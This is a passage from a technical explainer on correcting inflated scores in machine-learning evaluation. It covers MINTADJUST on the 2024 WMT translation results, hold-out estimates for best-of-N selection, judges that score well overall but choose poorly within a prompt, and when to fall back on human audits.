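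Pombal and colleagues tested the method on 11 language pairs from the 2024 WMT competition, using only comparisons between Tower and another system. The table shows how closely each method's verdicts, and its confidence in them, matched those of human raters, with 1 being a perfect match. The strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All rivals | Strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
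| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST, main version | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The main version made practically no difference to the score against all rivals and very little against the strong ones. Using only metrics that rely on a reference translation as inputs raised the score against all rivals to 0.8512, and it reached 0.8656 when the regression also learned from every other system's translations instead of just Tower's. But 0.8656 is the best of 18 versions on the same test data, so it probably overstates how well that version would do elsewhere. A much simpler method, rescaling the same reference-based metrics and averaging them for each translation, scored 0.8457, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing better metrics rather than from the regression.

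The method assumes that optimisation distorts the other metrics less than it distorts COMET. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics are biased too, and hope that combining many of them dilutes each one's bias, but this can't dilute a bias they all share. The version using only word- and character-overlap metrics, which are the least like COMET, scored just 0.6074 because those metrics are poor measures of quality. The method can also remove real improvement if only COMET detects it.

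These tests also measured only how well MINTADJUST ranks systems, not whether the size of an adjusted gain is right, so a developer shouldn't report the difference between the original and adjusted gains as the amount of inflation.

### Separating selection from evaluation in best-of-N

The inflation from reusing a winner's selection score is easier to remove, because it comes from noise and the developer can get new scores from the judge. Shah and Li's hold-out method works with existing scores, as long as the judge scored every output more than once. In this example, a judge has scored each of three answers to one prompt three times.

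| Answer | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.00 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7.67 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 |

Choosing the answer with the highest average and reporting that average gives 7.67. The hold-out method instead uses two columns to choose the winner and the remaining column to evaluate it:

- The first two columns favour A, whose third score is 6.
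- The last two columns favour B, whose first score is 6.
- The first and third columns favour B, whose second score is 8.

The estimate is the average of these three held-out scores, 6.67. The estimate from a single prompt is very noisy, but the average over many prompts is unbiased, because the score used to evaluate an answer is never used to select it.

The table contains three scores per answer, but the estimate applies to a system that chooses with two. In general, suppose each answer has K scores available and the real system uses J scores per answer to choose. Shah and Li prove that existing scores can give an unbiased estimate for every kind of score noise only if J < K. A developer who has scored each answer only once therefore can't get such an estimate from those scores.

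The alternative is to choose the winner using all the available scores and then score it again with the judge. For a system that picks the best of 16 answers using one score each, this takes 17 calls to the judge. This method evaluates the system that users get, so it's usually the better option when the judge is still available.

Both methods require the repeated scores to be independent. Shah and Li simulated scores whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, with part of that noise staying the same each time the judge scored a given answer. When repeated scores of an answer had a correlation of .4, the hold-out estimate was still 0.135 too high. They tested the method only on simulated scores, so they don't show how independent a real judge's scores are.

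Even fully independent scores do not remove the judge's systematic bias. The developer still needs human grades of the selected answers to correct it. Grading a random sample of all candidates would understate the bias, because selection favours answers that the judge overrates.

### When a good overall score hides poor choices

Correcting the reported average also doesn't make the judge better at choosing answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference grades. The correlation across all answers was .47, but choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt gained only 21% as much over random choice as perfect selection would have.

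Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Best-of-N has to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation was only .27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, best-of-N picks one at random and the quality averages about 0.74, however well the judge distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones.

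Calibrating a score with a curve that never falls as the score rises can't correct the ranking of the answers, because it leaves their order unchanged apart from any new ties. When Landesberg applied such curves to five judges, the overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, but the benefit from selection didn't improve. A developer could therefore calibrate a judge, see much better agreement with people, and still give users almost the same answers.

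With two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, but in two smaller tests with four answers per prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. The developer should therefore test the judge on the same number of answers as the product uses. Those answers should also be similar in quality, because including a deliberately bad one raised the overall correlation from .47 to .82 without making the judge any better at choosing among the others.

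### Removing the optimised part

When the evaluator is a composite that includes the reward model, the developer can remove the reward model's score and recalculate both systems' results without new data. Suppose an index averages the scores of four graders, one of which is the reward model. After training, the reward model's score rises by 12 points and the others rise by 4, 3 and 1. The index rises by 5 points, but the average gain without the reward model is about 2.7. If the graders whose scores rose by 4 and 3 come from the reward model's family, removing them as well leaves a single grader with a gain of 1 point. The developer should report all three figures, since the right one depends on how much error the related graders share.

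The 2024 translation results show that removing the optimised metric can fail to correct a score at all. Pombal and colleagues built a version of WMT's automatic ranking that left out COMET and combined the other metrics. It matched human verdicts on Tower slightly less well than COMET did, at 0.8199 against 0.8277. Most of the remaining metrics were neural and probably shared some of COMET's errors. Removal can also leave too little of the original metric. The speech metric COVL nearly duplicates PESQ, so removing PESQ effectively leaves a different metric that wasn't designed to measure overall quality.

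Subtracting an estimate of the shared error can correct for the remaining contamination. The third-measure formula from earlier uses human grades of the baseline's outputs to estimate what share of the measured gain isn't real. If that share is 23%, a measured gain of 16 points becomes 16 × 0.77, or about 12.3 points.

The calculation uses the baseline's outputs to forecast how much of the gain will be spurious. For the reward models that Wang and colleagues studied, the forecast of about 29% was roughly right for best-of-N but much too low for reinforcement learning. A developer who subtracted 29% after reinforcement learning would have reported 71% of the gain as real, when the gold reward models confirmed only 34% to 59%. The method is reasonable for light selection or for planning the size of an audit before training, but it is too optimistic for a long training run.

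### When to correct and when to refuse

A developer should correct the evaluator's score when independent people have graded random samples from both systems and the evaluator has graded many more outputs. The correction is worthwhile only if it narrows the interval, which happens when the differences between the two sets of grades vary less than the human grades, as in the worked example, where the standard deviations were 0.4 and 0.5. The developer should report the uncorrected gain next to the corrected one. For best-of-N, the human grades should come from the selected outputs, and the developer should also check how well the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, a within-prompt correlation of about .4 was enough for roughly half of the possible improvement.

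The audit score alone is better when the evaluator adds little, either because it has graded only the outputs that people graded, because it can barely distinguish good outputs from bad ones in either system, or because a program can check every output. An audit gain is also easier for readers to understand than a corrected one, so narrowing the interval by a few percent may not justify the extra calculation.

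Sometimes the real gain can't be estimated from the available data. This happens when only the baseline was rated before reinforcement learning, or when all the automatic metrics are related to the reward model. Applying MINTADJUST or removing a component can still provide a useful warning. If the gain shrinks a lot, the developer has a good reason to pay for human ratings, but if it doesn't, the metrics may share the same error. Until those ratings exist, the developer can say only that training raised the evaluator's score.

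Too few ratings lead to the same conclusion. With 30 ratings per system instead of 300, the interval in the worked example would run from about zero to 0.40, which is compatible with both no improvement and no inflation. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result. This advice is easier to follow if the developer chooses the method, and the widest interval worth reporting, before anyone sees the scores.
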